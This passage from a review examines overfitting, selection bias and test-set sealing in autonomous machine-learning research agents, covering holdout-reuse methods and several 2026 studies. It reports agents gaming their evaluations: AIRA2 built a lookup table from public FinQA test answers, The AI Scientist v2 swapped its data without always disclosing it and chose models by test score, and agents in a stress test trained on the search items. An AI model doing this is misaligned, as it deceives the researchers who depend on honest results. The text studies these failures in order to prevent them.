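Toledo and colleagues also took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted whichever did best on the test. This improved performance by about 10%. The choice still depends on test scores, but it is among only three candidates. The gain therefore suggests that the agent could use validation scores to get close to its best candidates, but not to rank the top few.

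The change in performance over time is better evidence of a real problem, because it doesn't depend on an oracle. The greedy agent AIDE, with 20 runs per task, kept improving its validation scores for all 24 hours, while its true medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, the tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. The other greedy agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then declined, although validation scores kept rising.

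### A score the agent can't change

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested whether more reliable scoring would stop this decline. Their agent, AIRA2, worked on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours each, with eight GPUs and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as its language model, and attempted every competition three times. Their evaluation protocol makes four changes. It hides the labels of the search and selection sets from the agent and makes the final choice on the selection set, as described earlier. It also uses a separate program to score each candidate, rather than letting the agent report its own results, and keeps the data split the same for every candidate.

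A drawback of the protocol is that the agent trains on only 80% of the labelled data and doesn't retrain on the rest before it submits.

The main measure is the percentile rank, (N − R)/(N − 1) × 100, where R is the place the submission would have taken among N entries, so first place gives 100. For comparison, the researchers also ran the agent without the protocol and let it score its own candidates on its own splits, as the earlier agents had done.

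| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank with the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Any medal, with the protocol | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Any medal, without it | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Gold medal, with the protocol | 20.0% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Gold medal, without it | 12.9% | 30.7% | 32.7% |

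The agent gained another 4.2 points after the first day with the protocol, but made no further progress without it. With the protocol, its average rank rose on 24 of the 30 tasks between 24 and 72 hours, stayed the same on four, and fell on two by about two points each.

In the paper's text, the protocol's effect is 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the results table implies 15.0 and 19.7. The discrepancy may arise because some tasks had more runs than others, which could make an average over runs differ from an average over tasks. The medal rates without the protocol are all consistent with a total of 101 runs, whereas three runs on each of 30 tasks would make 90.

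The paper also says that performance without the protocol gets worse over time, but its table supports this only weakly. The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is much smaller than the standard errors of about four points, and the medal rate rose by a point over the same two days. A safer conclusion is that the agent stopped improving.

### Was the earlier decline only noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the decline that earlier studies had attributed to overfitting. They reason that if an agent overfits its search set, and the final solution is chosen using that same set, test performance should fall as the search goes on. When they chose this way, test performance kept rising for all 72 hours. Choosing with a selection set that the search had never used made only a marginal difference. An oracle that chose by test performance was ahead by about 4 percentile points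 at 24 hours and slightly less at 72, and some of that lead must be luck on the test set.

However, ordinary noise doesn't usually make a longer search pick a worse winner. If later candidates are as good on average as earlier ones, a longer search finds a better winner even with noisy scores, as in the earlier shrinkage example. The winner gets worse only if later candidates are worse on average or a few false scores are so high that no correctly scored candidate can beat them.

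In the paper's example of such a false score, an agent in a competition had to predict which of two chatbots people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. Its code stored the true outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect numbers, so the function found no matches and returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that selects candidates by this score will keep this one to the end.

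The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to hit a bug like this. If one candidate in 200 had one, the chance of at least one false perfect score would be 22% after 50 candidates and 63% after 200. The medal rates at 24 hours also fit this explanation. The protocol raised the share of runs with any medal by 11.3 percentage points but the share with gold by only 1.5, so it may have helped bad runs more than good ones. Each difference has a standard error of about seven points, so this is only weak evidence.

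The paper also blames lucky data splits, which I find less convincing as an explanation for agents that really used five-fold cross-validation.

Cross-validation tests on every labelled item once, so it uses ten times as many items as AIRA2's search set and should give less noisy scores. A more likely problem is that agents changed their validation method from one candidate to the next, which made the scores hard to compare.

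A harder objection to the paper's conclusion is that the protocol changes four things at once: it adds a separate selection set, scores candidates outside the agent, fixes the splits and hides the labels. The separate selection set probably contributed little, since choosing by the search set worked almost as well. Hiding the labels prevents real overfitting as well as noise. An agent that scores its own candidates has the validation labels, so it can tune its models on the same items it uses to evaluate them. Some of the earlier decline may have been this kind of overfitting, which Bertran and colleagues also saw in agents that had the validation items.

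Rising test scores don't rule out overfitting under the new protocol either, because overfitting can slow progress without reversing it. Comparing the two ways of making the final choice would miss part of this effect, because both start from the same pool of candidates, and the agent used scores on the search set to decide which candidates to build on.

Still, AIRA2 had far more opportunity to overfit than the earlier agents. Each of its runs used 576 GPU-hours, compared with 90 for the longest runs by Toledo and colleagues, and its average rank was still improving at the end. This is good evidence that an agent can search a fixed, hidden dataset for days without much harm, but weaker evidence about why the earlier agents declined.

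The number of evaluation calls may also have been modest. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that a conventional agent with one GPU can score between one and 20 candidates a day on the heaviest tasks. At that rate, eight GPUs would score between 24 and 480 in 72 hours. An agent that runs five-minute experiments, as autoresearch does, could score more than 480 in two days on a single GPU. The researchers say true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

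Hiding the test labels does not protect a benchmark if the answers are public. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but an audit of its code found that five of these 11 results relied on contaminated data or other unfair advantages. On FinQA, a question-answering dataset, the agent downloaded a public copy of the test answers and built a lookup table from them. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. Testing on newly written questions, rather than a different split of the old ones, would have exposed this immediately.

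### The gap on 18 research tasks

Zou and colleagues' benchmark tests agents on research problems such as privacy and continual learning instead of Kaggle competitions. It also scores every candidate outside the agent but has no separate selection set. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and attempted each task three times, for 324 runs in total.

The researchers measured the absolute gap between validation and test gains, so a winner that did better on the test also counted toward the average gap. The last column below shows how much of the average validation gain would have remained if the test gain had always been smaller than the validation gain.

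| Agent | Average test gain | Average gap | Surviving share in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 | 89% |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 | 85% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 | 87% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 | 77% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 78% |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.040 | 77% |

Most of the average gain therefore carried over to the test set for all six agents. The true loss is probably smaller than the table suggests, because some test gains must have been larger than the validation gains. If the two differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.031, the gap would still average 0.025 in size. However, the benchmark counts any result below the baseline as a gain of zero, which hides cases where the winner did worse than the baseline on the test set.

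The agents with the smallest gaps also had the largest test gains. Across individual runs, though, gap size and test gain were not significantly correlated (0.097, p = 0.08), so a run's gap is little help in predicting its test gain. Each run was tested only once, at the end, so these results can't show whether overfitting grew during the 100 steps.

Averages over 18 tasks can also hide a large loss on one of them. A gap of 0.03 is small next to a gain of 0.5, but on several tasks most agents had an average test gain below 0.03.

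### Good candidates that the agent didn't choose

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most dramatic failures. The researchers tested whether agents benefit from remembering earlier tasks by comparing agents that kept their files and history with agents that started every task afresh. Agents usually had 30 minutes per task. They could see the development data, including the labels, and chose which of their candidates to submit as final. The researchers then scored all the candidates on hidden data.

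The paper defines *selection regret* as the best hidden score among a run's candidates minus the hidden score of the one the agent chose. This is another oracle comparison, so even an agent that chooses sensibly will have some regret. The paper reports only the difference in regret between agents with and without memory, which ranged from −0.7 to +1.3 points on a 100-point scale across the five models. Taking the difference should cancel much of the advantage the oracle gets from luck. Memory of earlier tasks evidently had little effect on how well the agents chose, but the difference doesn't show how well they chose overall.

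Two runs went badly wrong.

| Task | Candidate | Development data | Hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a formula (R², higher is better) | Found after 7.3 minutes | 0.961 | 0.593 |
| | Final choice | 0.99979 | −1.354 |
| Forecast energy data (error, lower is better) | Found after 4.5 minutes | 0.453 | 0.545 |
| | Final choice | 0.417 | 1.049 |

In the first run, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had to recover a formula from noisy data. It quickly found a simple formula that did reasonably well on the hidden data, then added terms for several other variables until the formula fitted the 384 development examples almost perfectly. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. The final formula's R² on the hidden data was far below zero, and its selection regret was 41.3 points.

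The hidden score averages two tests, one within the range of the development data and one outside it, so this may not be the clear case of overfitting it appears to be. If the formula was nearly perfect within that range, its R² outside it must have been about −3.7. In that case, a fresh sample from the original range might have confirmed the formula, and only data from outside that range would have revealed the problem.

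In the second run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol kept adjusting how it combined several forecasting models. Its error fell by 8% on the development data but nearly doubled on the hidden data. The agent may have overfit the development data, or the series may have changed, since the hidden data came from a later period. Qin and colleagues recommend that agents keep their best simple candidate and test any replacement on several time periods. They picked these two runs to illustrate failure, so the runs don't show how often agents choose this badly.

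An agent can also submit a candidate that scored lower during the search than another it had found. *Beyond Final Scores* compared each run's final submission with the run's best score. On average, the final submission kept between 80.4% and 98.8% of the best score, depending on the language model. Agents had the most trouble preserving and recovering their progress on tasks that involved developing models. Part of the loss is only apparent, because selection bias inflates the best score. A program that automatically saves and submits the best-scoring candidate could prevent much of the rest, but it would not have helped in the two runs above, where the agent submitted the candidate with the better development score.

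## Does it help to limit what the agent learns from the test set?

An agent can adapt to a search set only through what it learns about the set, so showing it less should reduce overfitting. Two methods from 2015, Thresholdout and the Ladder, limit this information and come with mathematical guarantees. In 2026 Bertran and colleagues went further, telling their agents only whether each candidate beat the best one so far. The agents still found equally good models, and with 5,000 test items their scores were guaranteed to be accurate to within a few percentage points. With 200 items, the size of many safety benchmarks, the guaranteed margin of error is too wide to confirm most gains.

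### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the analyst full access to a training set but let her reach the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the program takes these steps:

1. It scores the candidate on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. It checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.01, plus a little random noise.
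3. If they are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst could have computed herself.
4. If they are not, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from an "overfitting budget".
5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

When a candidate has not overfit, the analyst learns only that the two scores are close, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. The noise hides the influence of any single item, a property called differential privacy. The number of calls that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with n, the number of holdout items, as long as the number of overfit candidates grows more slowly than n².

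Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 random attributes, random yes/no labels, and 10,000 records in each of the training and holdout sets. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 useless attributes pass this check by chance. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the same procedure no longer overfit it. In a second test, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

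The proof doesn't cover the experiment's settings because it requires far more data. The theorem requires about 55 million holdout items to answer 100 calls to within five points with a budget of ten. Splitting the data and using a new part for each call would take only about 166,000 items.

Another problem is that neural networks often score much higher on their training data than on any other data, so nearly every candidate would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. However, the proof works with any initial estimate of the score, so an agent could search freely on one dataset while Thresholdout checks its scores against another.

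### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, which only have to display the best score so far. If a new candidate's error rate is lower than the best reported one by more than a step size η, the Ladder reports the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the old one. For example, if η is one percentage point and the best reported error rate is 20%, the Ladder reports 20% for a candidate with an error rate of 19.4% and 18% for a candidate with 18.3%.

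The error rate can fall by η at most 1/η times, so most answers in a long search are repeats. This limits the number of different feedback records an agent could receive, and so the number of candidates the guarantee has to cover. A smaller η allows more improvements and reveals more, while a larger η makes the reported scores less precise. With the best compromise, the error after k calls is at most proportional to

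(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's proven error limit grows far more slowly with k than the worst-case error of ordinary scores, but this advantage appears only in very long searches. For 100 calls to a test set of 10,000 items, the limit is about 15 points even with a well-chosen η. The majority vote over random answers would need about 3,000 calls to inflate an ordinary score by that much.

The Ladder does much better in practice than this limit implies. Blum and Hardt tested a version that doesn't require choosing η. It reports a new score only if the candidate beats the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. They attacked this version on the 4,000 random labels from their earlier experiment, adapting the majority vote to count only the lists that had set a new best score. The final score was inflated no more than expected from picking the best of that many random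 lists. Few lists counted in the vote, because each new best score is harder to beat.

They also replayed the 1,785 submissions from the Kaggle photo-quality competition through the Ladder. Only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences from Kaggle's own ranking were not statistically significant. But the contestants had developed their models using Kaggle's ordinary scores, so the replay can't show whether they would have done as well with less feedback.

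Giving each of several parallel agents its own Ladder on the same data weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Eight agents with separate Ladders would need eight times as many items, or would have about twice the error. A single Ladder with one shared best score avoids this, because its guarantee depends only on the total number of calls.

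### One bit per call

Bertran and colleagues don't show the agent any scores at all. Before the search, they set a maximum number of calls and a maximum number of improvements, 50 and seven in their experiments. The search then works as follows:

1. The agent submits a candidate.
2. A separate program scores it on the search set and compares it with the best score so far.
3. If the new score is better, however slightly, the program stores the candidate as the new best and returns "improved". Otherwise, it returns "not improved".
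4. After 50 calls or seven improvements, the search ends and the stored candidate is the result.

The agent learns nothing about the search set except a string of at most 50 bits. If its random choices are fixed in advance, this string determines everything it does. Each possible string then leads to one candidate, and one could in principle list all these candidates before seeing the search set. The standard guarantee for fixed candidates therefore applies, with the number of possible strings in place of the number of candidates. Dwork and colleagues had used a similar counting argument for SparseValidate, a method that answers yes/no questions about a holdout set and stops after a fixed number of yeses.

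The first candidate always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. When the agent reaches its jth improvement, the other j − 1 can have occurred at any of the remaining T − 1 calls, where T is the maximum number of calls. The number of possible records is therefore

N_j = (T − 1)! / ((j − 1)! (T − j)!)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every new best score lies within

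√(ln(2N_j/δ_j)/(2n))

of the candidate's true performance. The δ_j are shares of the total error probability δ. With δ = 0.05 divided equally among seven improvements, each share is 0.00714. For the seventh improvement in 50 calls, N_7 is 13,983,816 and the logarithm is 22.1, so the margin with 5,000 items is √(22.1/10,000) = 0.047, or 4.7 points.

| Improvement | Possible records | Margin with 200 items | Margin with 5,000 items | Margin with 50,000 items |
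|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 11.9 points | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 15.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 19.7 points | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 23.5 points | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |

Withholding the scores reduces the margin more than limiting the number of improvements does. With 5,000 items and no limit on improvements, the margin after 50 calls would be 6.1 points. If the agent saw every score in full, the margin would be more than 20 points by the same argument.

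These margins apply to single scores, but a gain is the difference between two scores. Proving that the seventh improvement is better than the first candidate requires that their intervals not overlap, which takes a measured gain of 7.1 points with 5,000 test items and 35.4 points with 200. The small test is the main obstacle, since even 50 candidates fixed in advance would have a margin of 13.8 points on 200 items.

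Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter margin for accuracies far from 50%. On CIFAR-10, where the final accuracy was about 94%, the margin shrank from 4.7 points in both directions to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above. This helps with safety benchmarks on which most models score close to 100%, but the margin is still too wide. A score of 94% on 200 items would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 77% and 99.6%.

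The limits have to be set before the search, because the guarantee no longer holds if someone chooses them after seeing how many improvements the agent has made. Luck can also use up the allowance, because even the smallest improvement counts. If none of the 49 changes after the first candidate had any effect, three or four of them would still set a new best score. Requiring a minimum gain, as the Ladder does, would save some of the allowance for real improvements. Limiting only the number of calls may not help much, since the automated weak-to-strong project reported that capping submissions helped only at extreme limits.

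Agents often get more information than this. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the prompts and tools of a second model that fixes software bugs. After each round, the first model learns the second's accuracy on 50 validation tasks and which tasks the latest edit fixed or broke, but it never sees the tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback can make the validation score too high. For six rounds and 50 tasks, the counting argument gives a margin of 28 points if the first model learns only whether each round was an improvement, and 52 points if it sees the scores. If it also learns which tasks passed, the guarantee becomes useless.

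A gain can be real even if the guarantee about it is useless. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the rewritten system solved 41.1% of 108 new tasks, compared with 34.0% for the original. This result comes from a single search and a small test, but it is better evidence about that gain than any bound based on the 50 validation tasks.

### Did the agents need the scores?

Bertran and colleagues ran Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting incomes from census data. The agents could never open the search set and had to request feedback through a separate program. Each task also had a sealed set of the same size, which the experimenters used to check the results afterwards.

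When the agents saw full scores, they ran for up to several hundred iterations, and their results on the search set and the sealed set stayed close on all eight tasks. This is partly because each search set had at least 5,000 items. An accuracy of 94% on 5,000 items has a standard error of only 0.3 points, so picking the highest score inflates the result only slightly. In the worst case, 300 calls to 5,000 yes/no items could produce a false gain of about eight points, but the gaps between the agents' search and sealed results were far smaller.

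The researchers then repeated the searches with one-bit feedback, running each version three times per task. On the sealed sets, agents given one bit did as well as or slightly better than agents given full scores on all eight tasks. Three runs are too few to rule out a small loss, but withholding the scores clearly didn't do serious harm to the search. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between approaches that differed enough for "improved" or "not improved" to identify the better one. An agent making small adjustments to a nearly finished model might need more detailed feedback.

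On the five classification tasks, the guaranteed margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between the two sets ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points, and all fell within the margins. In several cases, the intervals for early and late candidates didn't overlap, which shows that the agent had made real progress. But a gap of 1.9 points is larger than many of the gains reported for research agents.

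### Can a fresh agent repeat the result from 32 tokens?

The same study also tested for overfitting by limiting what an agent could pass on. Whenever an agent with full scores set a new best, a second agent read its logs and summarised the method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent then had to build the model from this summary and the training data, without access to the first agent's code or logs, or to the search set.

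A good method usually consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate, which another capable agent can follow from a short summary. Details of thousands of test items don't fit in such a summary, so a gain that depends on them should disappear. One of the longer summaries, at 64 tokens, described a method for classifying the sentiment of sentences. It gave only the name of a pretrained model, the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings.

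| Task | Items in the search set | Results matched from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| Image generation (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Predicting people's preferences between answers | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Language modelling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

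The fresh agents matched 38 of the 41 results, and doubling the summaries to 64 tokens didn't raise that number. In a separate test with a language model that had about 30 non-default settings, performance held up with summaries as short as 16 tokens. It dropped sharply at eight tokens, when the summary no longer included the batch size and some other important settings.

The fresh agents might have succeeded without the summaries, because they already know a lot about machine learning. To check this, Bertran and colleagues gave some of them an empty summary on six of the tasks. These agents did about as well as the original agent's first candidate. On the census data, for instance, they averaged 79.2%, compared with 78.4%. None came close to the original agent's later results, so the summaries did convey what the original agents had found.

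However, the test is too coarse to confirm small gains. A fresh agent counts as matching the original if the original's score is at most 5% higher in relative terms. If the original scored 94%, a fresh agent would pass with 89.5%, so a false improvement of one or two points could still pass. A stricter limit would require several runs of each fresh agent to distinguish a missing gain from an unlucky seed.

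The mathematical guarantee for short summaries is also weaker than the one for one-bit feedback, because there are so many possible 32-token texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the margin of error is about 20 points on 5,000 items. Bertran and colleagues note that most of these texts would never occur as summaries, so the true risk should be lower. The guarantee also covers only the fresh agent's model. A good score for that model suggests that the original method was sound, but it doesn't prove that the original score was right.

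### When agents had the answers

The test would be of little use if overfit results also passed it, so Bertran and colleagues ran a stress test. They gave agents the labelled search items and told them that their only goal was to maximise the score. They also made overfitting easier on several tasks. For CIFAR-10, they cut the search set from 5,000 images to 200 and made 10% of the labels wrong.

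The agents soon trained their models on the search items, by mixing them into the training data or by fine-tuning on them at the end. The researchers counted a result as overfit if its score on the search set was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than its score on the sealed set. By this definition, 38 of 102 results were overfit. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to match all 38 of these results, and they also failed to match six of the other 64.

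| Result | Fresh agent failed | Fresh agent matched it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfit | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Not overfit | 6 | 58 | 64 |

All 38 were easy to catch because the agents overfit crudely, by training on the search items. A fresh agent without those items can't do the same, even if its summary recommends it. An agent that gradually adapts to its scores over hundreds of calls would be harder to catch, especially if only a point or two of its gain is false. Any result with a gap of less than 10% counted as honest in this test, so some of the six false alarms may have been milder cases of overfitting.

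False alarms would also matter more in normal use. The test wrongly flagged about 9% of the results that weren't overfit. If one result in 20 were overfit and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flagged results would be overfit. A failure to reproduce is therefore a reason to check the result on new data, but it doesn't prove overfitting.

Every task in the stress test combined the aggressive instruction with access to the search items, so the test can't show whether an agent given the same instruction would overfit if it received only scores or single bits. The one-bit guarantee would still hold under that instruction because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, but it does require that the agent have no other way to learn about the search set.

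### What the guarantee leaves out

A one-bit search limits the error from luck in the choice of test items and from adapting to them. The guarantee applies only to one trained model, not to whether the same recipe would do as well with a new seed. The fresh agents provide some evidence on this because they train their own models. Neither method tests whether a gain carries over to another benchmark, and a shortcut such as "pick the most common answer" fits easily into 32 tokens.

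An agent can also learn about the test set from pretraining rather than from feedback. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SST-2 have been public for years, so a language model may have seen their test items, or papers about which methods score best on them. Bertran and colleagues argue that their agents weren't relying on memorised data, because they improved over many iterations instead of starting with their best model. Very short summaries also led to worse results, which would be surprising if the fresh agents already knew the answer. For a similar reason, the researchers banned pretrained image models on ImageNet.

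The small gaps between the search set and the sealed set are weaker evidence against contamination. For most tasks, Bertran and colleagues made both sets by randomly splitting a public test set. If the agent's knowledge of that test set inflated its scores, it would inflate both about equally, and the gap would stay small. The best evidence comes from the synthetic gene data, which they generated themselves. The two scores stayed close on that data too. They recommend testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

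## How is a final test set kept sealed from the agent?

A sealed test set gives the agent no information until the search is over, so neither selection bias nor adaptive overfitting can inflate the final score. Even one-bit feedback would reveal something about the test items at every call.

Many agent benchmarks have no held-out test set to seal. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined 33 benchmarks and found that 17 had no held-out data and no stated plan to add any. They argue that the more general the claim, the more the held-out data should differ from the development data. For example, WebArena tests web-browsing agents on 812 tasks, most on copies of six websites, and has no held-out tasks. The agent STeP led its leaderboard with 35.8%, using hand-written rules for tasks in the benchmark. One rule finds a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to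 the web address. This wasn't cheating, because STeP's developers had set out to solve known tasks, but the score is a poor guide to how the agent would do on other websites.

### Six rules

A seal has to cover the people who see the results as well as the data:

1. The sealed items and their labels stay outside the agent's workspace, and the agent can't get them elsewhere, such as from a public copy on the internet.
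2. A separate process that the agent can't edit computes the score.
3. Nobody passes a sealed score to the agent, or to the program that directs it, before the search ends.
4. The researchers choose the winner and freeze its code before they open the set.
5. A log records every opening, with the date, the version of the method and everyone who saw the result.
6. A rule written in advance specifies when the set is spent and needs replacing.

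*Scientist World* (2026), an environment in which AI agents carry out research tasks, enforces several of these rules in software. The test files don't exist in the workspace during the search. Afterwards, the program makes the method's directory read-only and builds the test evaluator from a copy the agent has never touched. If the test crashes, the agent gets five turns to repair things like missing packages, but it can't change the method or see the test data. *AIRA_2* computes test scores during the search but doesn't send them to the agents or to the program that coordinates them.

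The agent can know that the sealed set exists. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to process transcripts of Quran recitations. Some agents had memorised the examples, but this stopped once their instructions included a paragraph about a held-out set.

### A seal in practice

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research for Materials*, used a sealed set to check an agent's work on ten tasks from Matbench, a public benchmark for predicting material properties. They ran seven searches with 701 attempts in total. Each search could change only one part of the program: the input features, the model, the way the program represents chemical elements, or the training data. The agent saw only its average score from five-fold cross-validation on the search data.

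When the searches ended, the researchers froze each winner and recorded its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code. For each task, they used the cross-validation scores to choose between the winners and the baseline. They scored all of them on the sealed data only after making this choice. The agent's code received the sealed inputs without their labels, which only the evaluator could read. Scoring the alternatives as well showed how good the choice had been, and couldn't bias it because it was already fixed.

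On nine of the ten tasks, the chosen option was also the best on the sealed data. A change to the representation improved results by 1.4% on average during the search but made them 3.0% worse on the sealed data, which exposed the gain as false.

The one choice that failed was for predicting the energy needed to peel a layer off a crystal. New features had cut the error from 42.85 to 38.79 in the search, but on the sealed data the baseline had a slightly lower error, 25.53 against 26.11. This sealed set had only 128 materials, and the baseline's error on it was 40% lower than in the search. A few unusual materials probably have a large effect on the error, so the reversal may be due to chance.

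### When is the set spent?

The strictest rule allows the final test set to be used only once. *SoL-Pi* rejects a candidate that fails the held-out check, and the failure doesn't trigger further search. It also fixes the acceptance criteria before the experiments begin and keeps them out of the agent's reach.

We can use the counting argument behind one-bit feedback to estimate how much a looser rule would widen the error margins. Suppose a sealed set has 2,000 items and the researchers open it ten times. With 95% confidence, the margins below hold for all the scores at once.

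| How the researchers use the set | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| One candidate, one opening | 3.0 points |
| Ten candidates, all fixed before the first opening | 3.9 points |
| Up to ten in turn; the agent learns only that each one failed, and stops at the first pass | 3.9 points |
| Ten in turn; the agent learns whether each one passed and always continues | 5.2 points |
| Ten in turn; the agent sees every score | 13.4 points |

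The third rule is statistically no more demanding than the second, because the only record that can precede the agent's tenth candidate is nine failures in a row. Limiting the test set to one opening is therefore more cautious than the mathematics requires, provided that the only result released is "failed". This is hard to guarantee, because a researcher who sees which items a candidate got wrong, or by how much it missed, can pass on far more than one bit in a casual suggestion for the next search.

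Ning and colleagues used their sealed set a second time after scoring the separate winners. They combined the feature and model changes without further tuning, and the average improvement on the six tasks with crystal structures rose from 19.0% to 26.3%. They already knew that these two kinds of change had done best on the sealed data. The same two had also stood out in the search scores, so the bias is probably small, but the combined result is more open to bias than the nine confirmed choices. The researchers left it out of their main result.

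### Choosing the winner by its test score

A seal can fail simply because someone uses the test scores to choose among the finalists, which brings selection bias back.

In the experiment with reversed test scores mentioned earlier, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It used an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could know it from pretraining. From each of 20 projects, it took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Each system made 200 choices with the normal test scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

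| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Using the test set for selection means the reported score is no longer a fair estimate. This is true even if a careful researcher rejects a candidate with excellent validation results because its poor test score could indicate overfitting or a bug.

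The resulting error is larger when the test set is smaller. Picking the best of five equally good candidates with 80% accuracy raises the measured accuracy by at most about half a point on the 10,000 test items in this experiment, but 3.3 points on 200 items.

Another experiment tested whether the systems looked at test labels. The experimenters made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, so no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%. They found no sign that the systems had looked at the labels, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and got a perfect score in three. It had often replaced the supplied data with a subset or data it had generated itself, and its papers didn't always disclose this. A separate evaluator that always scores the full test set would have helped, but hiding the labels would not have.

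The reversal test needs no new training once the candidates exist. Detecting selection afterwards is harder. An AI auditor with only the finished paper caught 32% of the cases in which a system had selected by test score, and it caught 67% with the logs and code. In both conditions it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean projects.

Some later systems are designed to keep test scores from guiding the agent's search. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) fixes the test split before the agent starts and gives the agent only the remaining data. Its developers then choose the agent's best model by a mechanical rule that ignores test scores, retrain it if necessary, and score it on the test split. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives its agent a development evaluator and forbids it to use the test evaluator to guide its exploration.

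These rules are for new systems, though, and don't show that the two older ones have changed. A result from The AI Scientist v2 is better evidence that the problem is fixable. It had the smallest gap between validation and test gains in the benchmark of Zou and colleagues, where no agent saw a test score. So a system with this problem may still produce gains that hold up on test data if its environment withholds the test scores.

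### Results that reach the next search through people

Sealed results can also guide a search if people act on them. The agents in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compete to write the fastest kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The agents never see an official score or rank, but from late October 2026 the people running the project used the public standings to allocate computing power. They moved parallel searches from problems where they were safely ahead to problems where they were close behind the leader. Each agent run received only a number of slots, so very little information got through, but the official results still influenced where the agents searched.

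In machine learning research, information from a sealed set usually reaches the agent more directly. A team opens the set, learns that one idea failed, and leaves that idea out of the next project's instructions. The sealed data has then influenced the new agent's search, even though the agent never saw it.

A team can check the seal by comparing its log of test set openings with the instructions for every later search. This takes little work if the log exists, but Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software, describes teams that keep no record of when or why they evaluated their models. It quotes guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that companies hoping to reuse test data should control their staff's access to the results, if necessary with a "firewall" around the developers. In the worst case, the FDA may ask for a new test set, which Innolitics estimates would cost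 many teams $100,000 to $500,000. That cost is why teams are tempted to reuse an old set, and why a log and a firewall are worth the trouble.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

Even if nobody opens the test set, a model's training data may contain items very similar to those in it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such items in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, even if the wording was completely different. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces.

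Standard filters mainly detect shared strings of text, so they miss most of these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters combined removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

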